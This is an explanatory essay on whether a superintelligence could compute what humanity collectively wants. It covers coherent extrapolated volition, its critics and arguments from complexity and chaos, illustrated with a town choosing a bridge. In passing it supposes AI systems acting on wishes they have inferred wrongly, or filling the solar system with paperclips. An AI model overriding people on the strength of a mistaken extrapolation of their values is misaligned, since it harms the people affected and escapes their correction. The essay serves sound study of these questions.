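# Can what humanity wants be computed? Complexity, feedback and the limits of a superintelligence

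## What it would mean to compute what humanity wants

Whether a computer could work out what humanity as a whole wants is a question in the theory of artificial intelligence, with older roots in economics and the study of voting. Several people who build AI or write about it have proposed that a very capable machine should act on humanity's wishes. That only makes sense if humanity has such wishes and the machine can find them. Critics say no computer could find them, however intelligent, because human preferences are too intricate and because people keep reacting to one another and to whatever anyone predicts or does on their behalf. Defenders reply that a good approximation would be enough, or a model of what people would want on reflection. Much of the disagreement arises because "cannot be computed" has at least five meanings, which a small example can separate.

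### A town and a bridge

Suppose the council of a riverside town with 1,000 voters has to choose between a road bridge, a footbridge and no bridge. The 400 traders want the road bridge most, then the footbridge, then no bridge. The 350 people who live along the bank want the footbridge most, then no bridge, and want the road bridge least because they dread the traffic. The 250 members of ferry families want no bridge. Their second choice is the road bridge, because it would at least bring jobs, while the footbridge would only take their passengers.

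A *preference* is one person's ranking of outcomes. The ferryman, for example, ranks no bridge first, then a road bridge, then a footbridge. AI Safety Book's *Preferences*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes stated preferences, which people express, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from their choices, and idealised preferences, which they would hold with perfect information and judgment. These can differ. A trader might tell the council she'd happily pay a toll but drive ten miles upstream to avoid one, and she might oppose the whole scheme if she knew how it would affect her rent. AI researchers often give each outcome a number, its utility, so that a machine has something to maximise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that people sometimes have no ranking between two options, and that a single number hides this.

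A *collective preference* is a ranking or scoring of outcomes that is said to represent what a whole group wants. To get one, the council needs an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective preference or choice. If it counts first choices, the road bridge wins with 400. If each voter instead gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, the footbridge wins with 1,100 points, against 1,050 for the road bridge and 850 for building nothing. The council could also hold two votes, one on which bridge is better and then one on whether to build it. The road bridge would beat the footbridge by 650 to 350, then lose to building nothing by 600 to 400. All three rules are sensible, but each picks a different winner from the same preferences.

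In a real town, people do change their minds. *Feedback* means that the results of earlier preferences and choices change later preferences. A woman on the riverbank hears both her neighbours speak up for the road bridge and decides she wants it too. The bridge opens, shops move towards it, the ferry families find other work, and twenty years later their children vote for a second one. *Feedforward* means that people change what they want or say now because of what they expect to happen, or expect someone to predict. If the town believes the council will approve the road bridge, people react before construction starts. Traders buy vans and want the bridge more. Some ferry families sell their boats and stop caring. Others protest louder than they feel, hoping for compensation.

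### Why anyone would want to compute it

In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had matured further together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used similar language in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He described solving alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend) as getting them to act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of failure was the social media feed, which serves people's short-term preferences so well that it overrides their long-term ones.

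Other proposals describe the mechanism in more detail. In one scheme, from Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog essay *Against Against Handover*, each citizen trains a personal AI on their political views. The AI negotiates with everyone else's AIs for thousands of hours, then votes as its owner would if smarter and better informed. The owner can always override it. For the bridge, 1,000 AIs would negotiate over tolls and ferry pensions. Small-scale attempts already exist. Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, and condensed them into 75 principles on which it could train a model. The British public research agency ARIA funded *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) under a project on aggregating people's safety preferences for AI.

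The subject became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that executives elsewhere were attacking a view her sources called common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to attribute to him the view that humans should surrender their free will. In the post reprinted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he described a smaller role for AI, helping citizens pool opinions and find common ground while humans go on making the political decisions. But to report the common ground on the bridge, a machine would still need a rule for turning 1,000 rankings into one summary, and the town's three rules have already given three different answers.

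### What a superintelligence could and could not do

*Superintelligence*, in this debate, means a hypothetical machine that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "Super Intelligence" as its official name for AI in general. The executive order, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes, simply borrows the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That usage has no bearing on the dispute.)

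*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses about the most generous definition of superintelligence available. Its machine has as much thinking power, memory and bandwidth as we like, but still has to obey the laws of physics. It can read every record in the town and talk to all 1,000 voters at once. It can also do mathematics that defeated everyone before it, which is no longer hard to imagine. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, in Common Dreams, connects the announcement with new warnings that superintelligence is close. But even this machine can't make a proved theorem false, or use thought to replace a measurement that physics forbids. Whether it would want to serve people is a separate problem. The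 argument here is about whether a willing machine could compute what humanity wants.

### Five meanings of "cannot be computed"

*There is no single right answer.* In the bridge vote, everyone's ranking is known and the arithmetic is easy, but "what the town wants" still depends on a rule that the rankings don't supply. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general result of this kind. As *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) states it, no rule can satisfy three modest-looking conditions at once when there are three or more options and only rankings to go on. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) concludes that society is a system of competing goals with no coherent overall objective. More computing power doesn't help here, because the machine already has the rankings and can do the arithmetic. Intelligence could help indirectly, since a clever planner might think of a fourth option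 that all three groups rank first, such as a road bridge well upstream with the ferry families running the tolls. Or the town might agree on a rule beforehand, and then there is a right answer under that rule.

*No algorithm gives the answer.* A problem is *computable* if some algorithm gives the right answer in a finite number of steps, however many. The bridge vote is computable under any definite rule, because an enormous but finite table could in principle list the winner for every possible combination of 1,000 rankings. To be uncomputable, the council's question would have to be open-ended, such as which toll policy will serve the town best over an unlimited future, given only patchy reports of how people are doing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to results showing that optimal planning under uncertainty is sometimes undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every case correctly.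 A faster machine can't change that, though it may still solve particular cases. Limiting how far ahead the council looks can make the problem computable again.

*An algorithm exists but takes too long.* Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* when the time and memory it needs grow manageably with its size. Suppose the bridge involves 40 yes-or-no details, such as lighting, a cycle lane and Sunday closing. That makes about a trillion possible packages, which a fast computer can score one by one. With 300 details there are about 2 × 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and doubling the computer's speed lets it handle only one more detail in the same time. Faster hardware therefore helps very little, but a better algorithm can help a great deal. If the details don't affect one another, each can be decided separately, which takes only 300 judgments. If they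 do interact, there may be no shortcut. Some of the planning problems that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite belong to a class, EXPTIME-complete, whose hardest instances provably need time that grows exponentially with their size. This is *worst-case hardness*, and it leaves open how hard the problems that a town or a planet actually meets would be.

*Nobody can get the data.* Some of what the council needs to know is in people's heads, and they may hide it, exaggerate it or never have put it into words. A superintelligence would be much better than a pollster at inferring it from limited evidence. There are also facts that no one, however clever, can measure well enough. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* gives an example. Each time the ball hits a disk, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large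 as the disks. At that rate, measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would let you predict only about four more bounces.

Heninger and Johnson think it likely that similar chaos in the brain makes some important parts of human behaviour unpredictable in principle, though they say the science of the whole brain is unsettled. They also grant that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its path is not. The council may have no idea how one trader will vote in ten years but still have a good estimate for all 400. That estimate becomes unreliable if the statistics themselves drift unpredictably, as they might in a town where the bridge changes who lives there.

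*The answer changes when someone announces it or acts on it.* Suppose the council's forecaster finds, correctly, that 60 per cent of voters will reject the road bridge, and publishes the figure. The riverbank residents feel safe and stay at home, the traders turn out, and the bridge passes. Had the forecaster announced that it would pass, the residents would have turned out and defeated it, so either announcement makes itself false. A smarter forecaster would allow for the reaction and look for a figure that comes true once people have read it. Such a figure sometimes exists, but that depends on the voters, and intelligence can't guarantee it. If there are several, the forecaster helps to decide the vote by choosing which one to publish. Keeping the forecast secret only helps until the council acts on it, since building the bridge also changes the town.

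### The two positions

The philosopher Magnus Vinding's 2018 essay *Is AI Alignment Possible?* argues against the idea that what humanity wants can be computed. People disagree about fundamentals. Some think the ideal future population is zero, others that it is enormous, and no single goal can serve both. One person's brain also holds too little information to rank more than a small fraction of the situations the future will bring. And preferences change with experience, so a little new knowledge can reverse a moral judgment, and even near-perfect information about someone's brain today wouldn't tell a machine for certain what they'd want later. On this view, the most anyone can hope for is a set of coarse rules that embody a compromise. These objections would apply however fast computers became, because the main one is that there is no answer to find. Vinding's points about new experience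 add that some of the data doesn't exist yet and that any answer would keep changing.

Those who think a machine could compute what humanity wants give it a smaller task than ranking every possible future. It would have to compare the available plans, avoid those that great numbers of people would hate, and correct course as people respond. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter argued similarly that the machine should be asked for plans that work without foreseeing the unforeseeable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also accepts that chaos sets real limits, but denies that they would stop such a machine from outsmarting humanity. Where people's wants still conflict, defenders look to what people would want with more knowledge and more time to think, and expect that they would then disagree less.

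## Coherent extrapolated volition and its own provision for unpredictability

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the most explicit plan for computing what people would want if they had more knowledge and more time to think. In it, Yudkowsky partly sets out a design and partly argues with himself, and he declared some of it obsolete before he published it. He anticipated the complexity objection, and much of the plan concerns what an AI should do when it can't tell what people would want.

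### From one man's wish to humanity's

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he'd choose it if he knew where the diamond was. *Extrapolation* means working out what a person or group would want under better conditions than the actual ones, and here the only improvement needed is that Fred knows where the diamond is.

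Extrapolating a person's wishes gets harder when he knows little about the question. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and someone wants his view on how to program a superintelligence. He'd need years of education first. His life could go several ways in those years, and the resulting Freds would probably write different programs. Still, some of his present wishes are relevant. He wouldn't want a machine to fill the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

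The *dynamic* is the procedure that does the extrapolating. It takes in a readout or an approximate model of someone's brain, along with whatever the AI knows about the world, and produces an account of that person's volition. Yudkowsky describes the step in between as "something complicated". He thinks ordinary programming could never produce it, so an already intelligent AI would have to learn how to do it. He therefore describes what to compute but gives no algorithm for computing it. Nobody can prove that the dynamic is or isn't computable until someone defines it much more exactly.

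The first condition for humanity as a whole, *knew more*, covers the diamond example. *Thought faster* includes thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simple one with three ropes and a teddy bear. A further condition, that people were more like the people they wish they were, deals with desires they would disown. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he's protecting others. Someone who could look inside his mind would see that he just hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by the plan if he hated less. The AI wouldn't count the murder as something Fred wants.

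The phrase *had grown up farther together* means that the AI has to extrapolate people's interactions too, instead of forecasting who each person would become if they made all their decisions alone. Yudkowsky includes these interactions because people change one another's minds, and some of what makes them kinder comes from being with others. The computation he wants therefore includes the feedback between people that critics regard as the fatal difficulty.

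The AI then looks for wishes on which these extrapolated people agree. It considers how strong and clear a wish is as well as how many people share it, so a strong, clear preference in 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one in 60 per cent. In the riverside town, the ferry families' fear for their living might outweigh a larger group's mild liking for a footbridge. Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing strength against numbers, so the council would still lack an aggregation rule. He hopes that a rough first version would be good enough to work out which rule people would prefer, and could then replace itself.

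### Spread, muddle and distance

*Spread* is the degree to which an extrapolated wish is unpredictable, intractable or random. For example, you may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, rather than being certain to want one or certain not to. The uncertainty may come from quantum events, causes that nobody has measured, or a calculation too long to finish. Yudkowsky can group these different senses of "cannot be computed" together because he wants the AI to respond to all of them in the same way, by treating the wish as undecided.

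*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, you wouldn't want a banana if you got one tomorrow, but you'd complain if you didn't get one. Even an AI that predicted both reactions perfectly would have no way to please you.

*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to your present self. Fred would agree about the diamond at once, so the distance is short. His change of heart about Steve is at medium distance, because he would need long education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious. At long distance, he would find the wish incomprehensible. Extrapolating people's wish to be better tends to add distance, and it can reduce or increase spread. It reduces spread if someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. It increases spread if someone hasn't decided what kind of person to be, because that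 uncertainty affects many later choices.

### What the AI does when it can't tell

Yudkowsky thinks real social interaction is probably intractable to predict, though no more so than a single person's volition. He also rules out a perfect simulation of people at any level of computing power, because quantum events would make the copy drift from the original. He asks instead for a confident statement about a whole population. For example, the AI might be 99 per cent sure that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78 and 82 per cent of people agreeing on some proposition, even if it couldn't predict much about any one of them.

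A calculation shows how much this depends on people making up their own minds. Suppose everyone has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing. If eight billion people decide independently, the share who agree will almost never differ from 80 per cent by even a hundredth of a percentage point. If people instead copy one another so heavily that humanity amounts to 100 equal blocs, each deciding as one, the typical error is about four percentage points, which is too wide for the example. To be 99 per cent sure of a result between 78 and 82 per cent, the AI would need roughly 2,700 independent blocs. So the statistical defence holds under a great deal of mutual influence, but fails if the influence is strong and reaches far enough.

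Where spread is high, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. It should also need less agreement to prevent an outcome than to steer humanity towards a particular one. Suppose there's an 80 per cent probability that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks that's a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. In the town, fairly modest agreement might be enough for the AI to stop a bridge that would flood the riverbank, but it would need far more to pick one of the three options.

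When spread and muddle are too great, the AI must leave the question pending rather than guess. It calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. Yudkowsky accepts that humanity may turn out to want nothing coherent. If humanity as a whole is too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt "must fail visibly and safely".

This answers much of the complexity objection. If no one can predict what people will want from their cities in 2100, that is an area of high spread, where the AI would stay out anyway. But the provision is less secure than it looks, because Yudkowsky made the rules that make prevention easier than steering optional within two days of writing them. He had begun to worry that they would make it too hard for people to agree on replacing the programmers' first version with a better one.

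A deeper weakness is that the AI has to estimate correctly how unpredictable people are. If its model of them leaves out some source of variation, it will find agreement that isn't there and act on it without detecting the error. Yudkowsky notes that this could happen because the AI may have to avoid, for ethical reasons, simulating people in enough detail to make the simulations conscious, and that restriction might bias its forecasts. As a possible backstop, he suggests a human "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

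Even a shutdown that works as planned is safe only in a narrow sense. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) asked what would then stop somebody else from building a superintelligence by other means. (SIAI was the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked.) The question is fair, and the dynamic has no provision for it.

### When the answer changes the people

The AI predicts what people will come to value, but its actions then become one of the main influences on those values. So to predict people's values, it also has to predict its own actions, which depend on that same prediction. Yudkowsky admitted in 2004 that he was still working out how to order the calculation to avoid infinite recursion.

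He does describe a way round a similar loop, the circular definition of wisdom as whatever you'd call wisdom if you were wiser. You can ask what definition you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then ask what that wiser self would choose, and repeat until the answer stops changing. An AI could try the same with its own influence by assuming some action, extrapolating how people would respond, revising the action and repeating. But, as with the town's forecast, the process might have no stable answer, or several.

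Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online guide to AI alignment to which Yudkowsky contributed, instead defines the target as what people would want if they knew more facts, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. It rejects using what civilisation will think in a thousand years, partly because the AI would influence that, and partly because without the AI people might have damaged their own minds by then. The people in the definition are hypothetical, so it doesn't have to account for the AI's effect on real people. That effect matters again as soon as the AI acts and changes real people's lives.

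The LessWrong forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* argues that people's values depend on their circumstances. A hunter-gatherer wants to be chief, but in other circumstances he might have become a computer scientist who wants to settle a conjecture about a mathematical game. The post denies that either set of values is what he "really" wants. A single AI in charge of the world would set everyone's circumstances, and so would help shape the values it was meant to serve. The mere existence of a machine that could answer any question might also spoil people's pleasure in finding things out.

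One commenter replied that the AI asks the extrapolated selves what their earlier selves should want, rather than what they want themselves, just as you can recommend a film you have no wish to see again. This answers the point about boredom well enough. Another commenter thought there were probably endless stable utopias that people would willingly choose, and suggested deliberately fitting the AI a little loosely to human wishes. Neither reply removes the circular influence, since even a loosely fitted AI would nudge people towards one of those utopias when they might well have been just as happy in another.

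### Does extrapolation lead anywhere in particular?

Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, doubted that the process would converge. He argued that a prediction is a probability distribution over possible futures, and that there may be no single collective volition that holds across all of them. Because the laws of physics are still unsettled, he found it hard to imagine convergence however powerful the machine. He preferred an AI that would keep interacting with people over one that worked out a "final" volition in advance.

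Yudkowsky's 2004 plan partly answers Hibbard's doubt. Yudkowsky also expects a range of possibilities, and he wants the AI to find measures that would be acceptable across that range. He has in mind emergency first aid for civilisation, with people's own votes taking over once they've grown up enough. Whether people would want to be saved from starvation hardly depends on unsettled physics. Hibbard's doubt applies much more strongly to detailed plans for a far future, which the AI is supposed to leave alone.

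Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect agreement on more than food. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses people would rather not have. He also argues that hatreds tend to cancel out, because each side hates the other, while the wishes of someone like Gandhi, who loves everyone, add up. His 2008 essay *The Meaning of Right* adds that people share an evolved psychology. When three people argue over a pie, the idea of giving each a third will occur to all of them. In a million years of thought they might come much closer together than they are in a heated argument, though he acknowledges that they might not.

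None of this is evidence that they would. Two people can share a sense of fairness and disagree completely about who counts. People might also agree on something nasty. Yudkowsky considers a world in which 80 per cent of people are selfish even after extrapolation, and vote for a right to create conscious beings and torture them. He calls this a real possibility and declines to rule it out in advance, because doing so would mean the programmers were imposing their own values on everyone else.

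Some critics think the matter is settled against him. A commenter on the forum post *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* flatly denies that all human values would converge on reflection, and wants researchers to redefine alignment as something possible. The defence on Arbital is that partial agreement is enough. If nearly everyone wants to avoid being turned into paperclips but people disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the paperclips and not interfere with the toppings. Even someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions can be sure of wanting a pizza that isn't poisoned.

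If the AI found no agreement on anything, Arbital's advice is to assume that you've probably picked a silly definition of volition and to think again. This advice has some merit, because an algorithm that can't detect a shared wish to avoid being eaten by machines probably has a fault. Taken too far, though, it would mean that no result could count against the theory. Arbital also warns against making a dozen attempts, because the one that finally passed would probably just be the first whose flaws nobody could see. Yudkowsky would let the programmers change only how far to extrapolate and which of two orders to run the steps in. If they still found no agreement, they'd have to accept that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense.

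Somebody must also decide whose wishes to include. Arbital proposes everyone now alive, as a simple boundary that people could agree on. A reader suggested alternatives: all creatures that an AI could plausibly extrapolate, all humans who have ever lived, future generations, or people in proportion to their present influence. The reader thought none of them stood out enough to end the argument. More intelligence wouldn't settle this, since the machine needs the list of people before it can find out what they want.

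### The order of the arguments

Even one person may not have an extrapolated volition. Vinding compares working one out to asking what our ancestors ten million years ago would have wanted done about space colonisation, or predicting from your brain today which dishes you'll like in twenty years, when some of the ingredients haven't been invented yet. After meeting a modest number of new arguments, he moved from classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness against suffering, to a negative form that gives priority to reducing suffering. In his view, calling the changed preferences an "idealisation" of the earlier ones makes no more sense than calling human DNA an idealisation of our ancestors' DNA.

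A defender can accept most of this. The extrapolation is supposed to add facts and arguments that aren't in anyone's head yet, so the answer needn't be there either. Fred's objection to a solar system full of paperclips shows that his present wishes can rule out some futures he has never imagined. Vinding's coarse rules allow for this. Vinding and Yudkowsky disagree about how much guidance would remain once an AI had discarded everything that present preferences leave open.

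But if the answer depends on what the AI adds, it may also depend on the order. In 2008 a commenter named Marcello raised this with Yudkowsky on his blog. Your mood when you hear an argument can affect whether you come to trust it, and the arguments you already trust affect how you hear the next. Small accidents early on could therefore leave the same person with quite different values. If the woman on the riverbank first hears that the road bridge will bring jobs, she may dismiss the complaints about traffic as snobbery. If she first hears about a child hit by a lorry, she may take the talk of jobs for a sales pitch.

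Ten arguments can come in 3,628,800 different orders, even if her mood never changes, but the AI wouldn't have to try them all. If it could simulate her at all, it could run about 2,400 orders chosen at random and usually estimate, to within two percentage points, how often she ended up in favour. Yudkowsky considered something close to this in the comments on *The Meaning of Right*, where he discussed extrapolating one person into a spread of outcomes and looking for agreement among them. The AI would learn something if she opposed the bridge in 97 per cent of the runs, but if she opposed it in only 55 per cent, it should leave the decision to her.

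The number of possible orders, then, is no obstacle. Choosing which orders to count is harder, because no one in real life hears arguments in a random order. A teacher would begin with the easy ones, and a campaigner with the frightening ones. The AI would also have to choose whether to imagine the woman calm or as upset as she'd be if the bulldozers were outside. Each choice could change the percentages, and Yudkowsky's condition that people be extrapolated as they would wish makes the right choice depend on the woman's own wishes, which are what is in doubt.

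Yudkowsky responds by giving up on a unique result. In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that "coherent" means that the AI should act only on the parts of people's wishes that cohere, not that their wishes will cohere. Where the process could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable options open. In 2004 he also allowed that different first versions of the dynamic might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He accepted this as long as "we end up in a Nice Place to Live."

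That's a good reply to anyone who fears that path dependence makes every outcome equally arbitrary. A person may be unable to say which of fifty good lives they would most want and still be sure they don't want to be tortured. But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that humanity wants one particular thing that a clever enough machine could find. Within the acceptable range, the outcome would depend on the programmers or on luck. Yudkowsky says as much, and adds that it might even depend on a bird chirping outside the programmers' window.

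### Whether to trust a better-informed self

Philosophers had already discussed some of the same questions in debates over *ideal-advisor theories*, which hold that what's good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for you as you actually are. In the mid-1990s David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised doubts about whether such an advisor could exist, and whether you'd have any reason to listen to it.

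Sobel argued that you can't fully understand some lives without living them. To compare life in a monastery with life in a touring band, your adviser, a fully informed version of you, would have to experience both. But having toured would change how the monastery feels. You could wipe the adviser's memory between lives and restore it at the end, but a single mind might not be able to hold both experiences together and judge them fairly. Sobel also feared that the adviser, used to something far better, might find your ordinary life so wretched that it would recommend death. Rosati asked whether the adviser would still be you. So much knowledge would change your character, and it isn't obvious why the resulting person's tastes should count for you.

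A reader's comment on Arbital answers the fear about death. If the adviser has only the knowledge and skills that you could have gained yourself with enough time and resources, it will think of you as misinformed but able to learn better. That helps, though it also limits what the adviser can know. Comparing whole lives is a serious problem for a theory that has to determine which life is best for you. It matters less for an AI that only tries to keep people away from disasters, because people can know they'd rather not starve without having lived as both a monk and a musician.

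Rosati's question is harder for an AI to avoid. Measuring the distance between you and the adviser helps, because the AI would trust a positive instruction less if the adviser had become more of a stranger to you. Yudkowsky also says that coherent extrapolated volition has no moral authority, and that he wouldn't feel obliged to change his mind if it disagreed with him. But if a superintelligence acts on the advice, the advice has power over you even if it has no authority. Yudkowsky would let an incomprehensible volition run the world only if there were a comprehensible reason, and people might disagree about what counts as a comprehensible reason.

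### Where its defenders stand now

Defenders no longer offer coherent extrapolated volition as the way to program the first powerful AI. Arbital calls it the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence if you're already extremely confident that you can align one with a complicated goal. For the first attempt, Arbital recommends a more limited machine that carries out particular tasks, and it keeps extrapolation as something rival groups could agree to do later. The idea is that people who disagree about the answer may still agree on how to find it, especially before anyone has seen the result, just as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on the experiment.

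People still disagree about whether human values would converge. LessWrong's topic page, last edited in April 2026, gives two main problems with the proposal, that human values may not converge and that it would be very difficult to build. The page also lists a December 2025 post that offers an alternative based on evolutionary psychology. An April 2026 post by Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, is titled *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*.

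Yudkowsky has become more doubtful about trying to implement coherent extrapolated volition. In a 2023 note on Arbital, he accepted Thomas Cederborg's objection to one method of combining people's extrapolated wishes. Under that method, everybody's representatives bargain, and if the talks fail, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Even if every other dictator would create heaven, the expected value of failed talks to the majority is 0.99 minus 1.00, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1 per cent can therefore demand almost everything in return for not carrying out their wish. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition. He added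 that humans of present intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it anyway, even with a long time to think it over.

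## The argument from complex systems and the reply that people are finite

To extrapolate people's wishes, a machine needs a model of people, and some critics think no model could ever be good enough. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as a human being, is mathematically impossible. Their expanded second edition (2025) keeps the core argument. The book is mainly about brains and language, but its central premise covers every complex system. If that premise is true, nobody can build an accurate model of a town or of humanity.

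### Why a model might never be accurate enough

The argument starts from the claim that the only way to get AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. To emulate any system, you need a mathematical model that predicts what it will do, and no such model is possible for a complex system. The brain is a complex system, so nobody can emulate it, and AGI can't exist. If you replace the brain with a society, you get an argument against computing what humanity wants. A machine would have to predict how people will respond to one another and to its plans, and no model can do that.

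Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, goes through the book's list of seven features that make a system complex. Most are easy to find in the riverside town.

- The system evolves. Its boundaries shift and new kinds of element appear. Once the bridge opens, the town has commuters, which it never had before.
- Its elements have different roles, which can change. Mass and velocity are enough to describe how Newton's bodies interact, but in a town it matters who is a ferryman and who is a trader, and the ferryman may become a toll collector.
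- All four basic physical forces act in it together. This may matter for a model of a cell, but it's hard to see what it adds to a model of voters.
- It is *non-ergodic*, which means that you can't predict its course by averaging over the states it could be in.
- It is driven. A reliable supply of energy stops it from settling into equilibrium, as a cup of tea does when it cools.
- It depends on context, because the line between the system and its surroundings keeps moving. A day-tripper who complains about the tolls may or may not be part of the town.
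- It is chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later.

When Landgrebe and Smith call something impossible, they mean that mathematics rules it out, not just that today's technology can't do it or that the laws of physics forbid it. One of their examples is the n-body problem, the problem of predicting how several bodies move under one another's gravity, which has no general solution in the form of a formula. But proving that there's no exact solution doesn't rule out an approximation that is good enough. Space agencies calculate orbits approximately, one small step at a time. As Simon points out, NASA's approximations were good enough for DART, which deliberately hit an asteroid, and for OSIRIS-REx, which brought back a piece of another.

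The book also makes some exceptions in biology, including models of certain features of infectious diseases. How an infection spreads depends on whether people travel, gather or stay at home, so a model of an epidemic is partly a model of a society. Modelling how an opinion spreads through a town is surely harder, but it's difficult to see why it should be impossible in principle if modelling an epidemic is possible.

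Simon also asks how people cope with hurricanes and stock markets, which nobody can predict accurately. If they don't really cope, a machine doesn't have to cope to match them, and if they cope by using rough and often mistaken models, a machine could do the same. A good mayor has no accurate model of 1,000 voters but still knows that flooding the riverbank would be unpopular. Rapaport (2023) makes a similar point in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He thinks the book shows only that a perfect emulation is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that perfection may not be necessary.

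The two men have since replied that they never asked for perfection. In their view, mathematics captures only regularities, so it can't give anyone a model of such a system at any level of exactness. They also trace the limit to the foundations of human mathematical skill, which they think are almost certainly biological. This is in tension with the book, where they attribute the limit to mathematics itself and explicitly not to the shortcomings of human brains. If the limit comes from human biology, it needn't apply to a machine.

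### Processes with no shortcut

The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram offers a different reason to doubt that anyone could predict a society, which he calls *computational irreducibility*. *Why humans won't control superhuman AIs* explains that even if you know a system's starting state and rules exactly, you may have no way to find the outcome except by running every step.

On a very long street, one household opposes building a bridge. Each week, every household looks at its two next-door neighbours, and opposes the bridge if exactly one of them did the week before. This process has a shortcut that lets a mathematician say straight away that after 1,024 weeks exactly two households will oppose the bridge, each 1,024 doors from the first opponent.

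Now suppose that a household opposes the bridge this week if exactly one of two things was true last week: its left-hand neighbour opposed it, or at least one of the household and its right-hand neighbour did. Wolfram calls this Rule 30 and suspects that it has no such shortcut, so you would have to work through the earlier weeks to find out who opposes the bridge in week 1,024.

The answer is still computable. A laptop can run 1,024 weeks of Rule 30 in well under a second, so you'd know the answer almost twenty years before the residents did. Coarse questions may also be easy to answer. Under Rule 30, roughly half of the households that the dispute has reached are against the bridge in a typical week. Irreducibility therefore prevents prediction only if the machine can't run the process faster than the world does or lacks the right starting data. For real people the data are the bigger worry,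 because nobody knows each person's rules or starting state exactly.

### Two runs a millionth apart

The *logistic map* shows how much a small error in the data can matter. The rule x → 4x(1 − x) turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next. Here x could represent the share of the town in favour of the bridge, with enthusiasm spreading until the bridge becomes so popular that people turn against it. No real town follows such a simple rule, but the rule is easy to run twice, starting once from 0.300000 and once from 0.300001.

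| Step | Run from 0.300000 | Run from 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.088 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 18 | 0.106 | 0.002 |
| 19 | 0.379 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The gap between the two runs first exceeds a tenth at step 18. Two steps later, 94 per cent of people favour the bridge in one run and 3 per cent in the other. On average the gap doubles at each step, and twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. If you measured the starting share a thousand times more precisely, you could predict only about ten more steps.

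But the long-run statistics are simple. From almost any starting point, x spends a third of its time above 0.75 and about a fifth above 0.9. Someone who knew the rule could calculate these fractions without knowing the starting share.

### Weather or climate?

Meteorologists can't tell you whether it will rain in a particular English town on 5 July ten years from now, but they can tell you that July there will be warmer than January. People who think what humanity wants can be computed hope that collective preferences resemble climate, with broad patterns that can be predicted even when the details can't.

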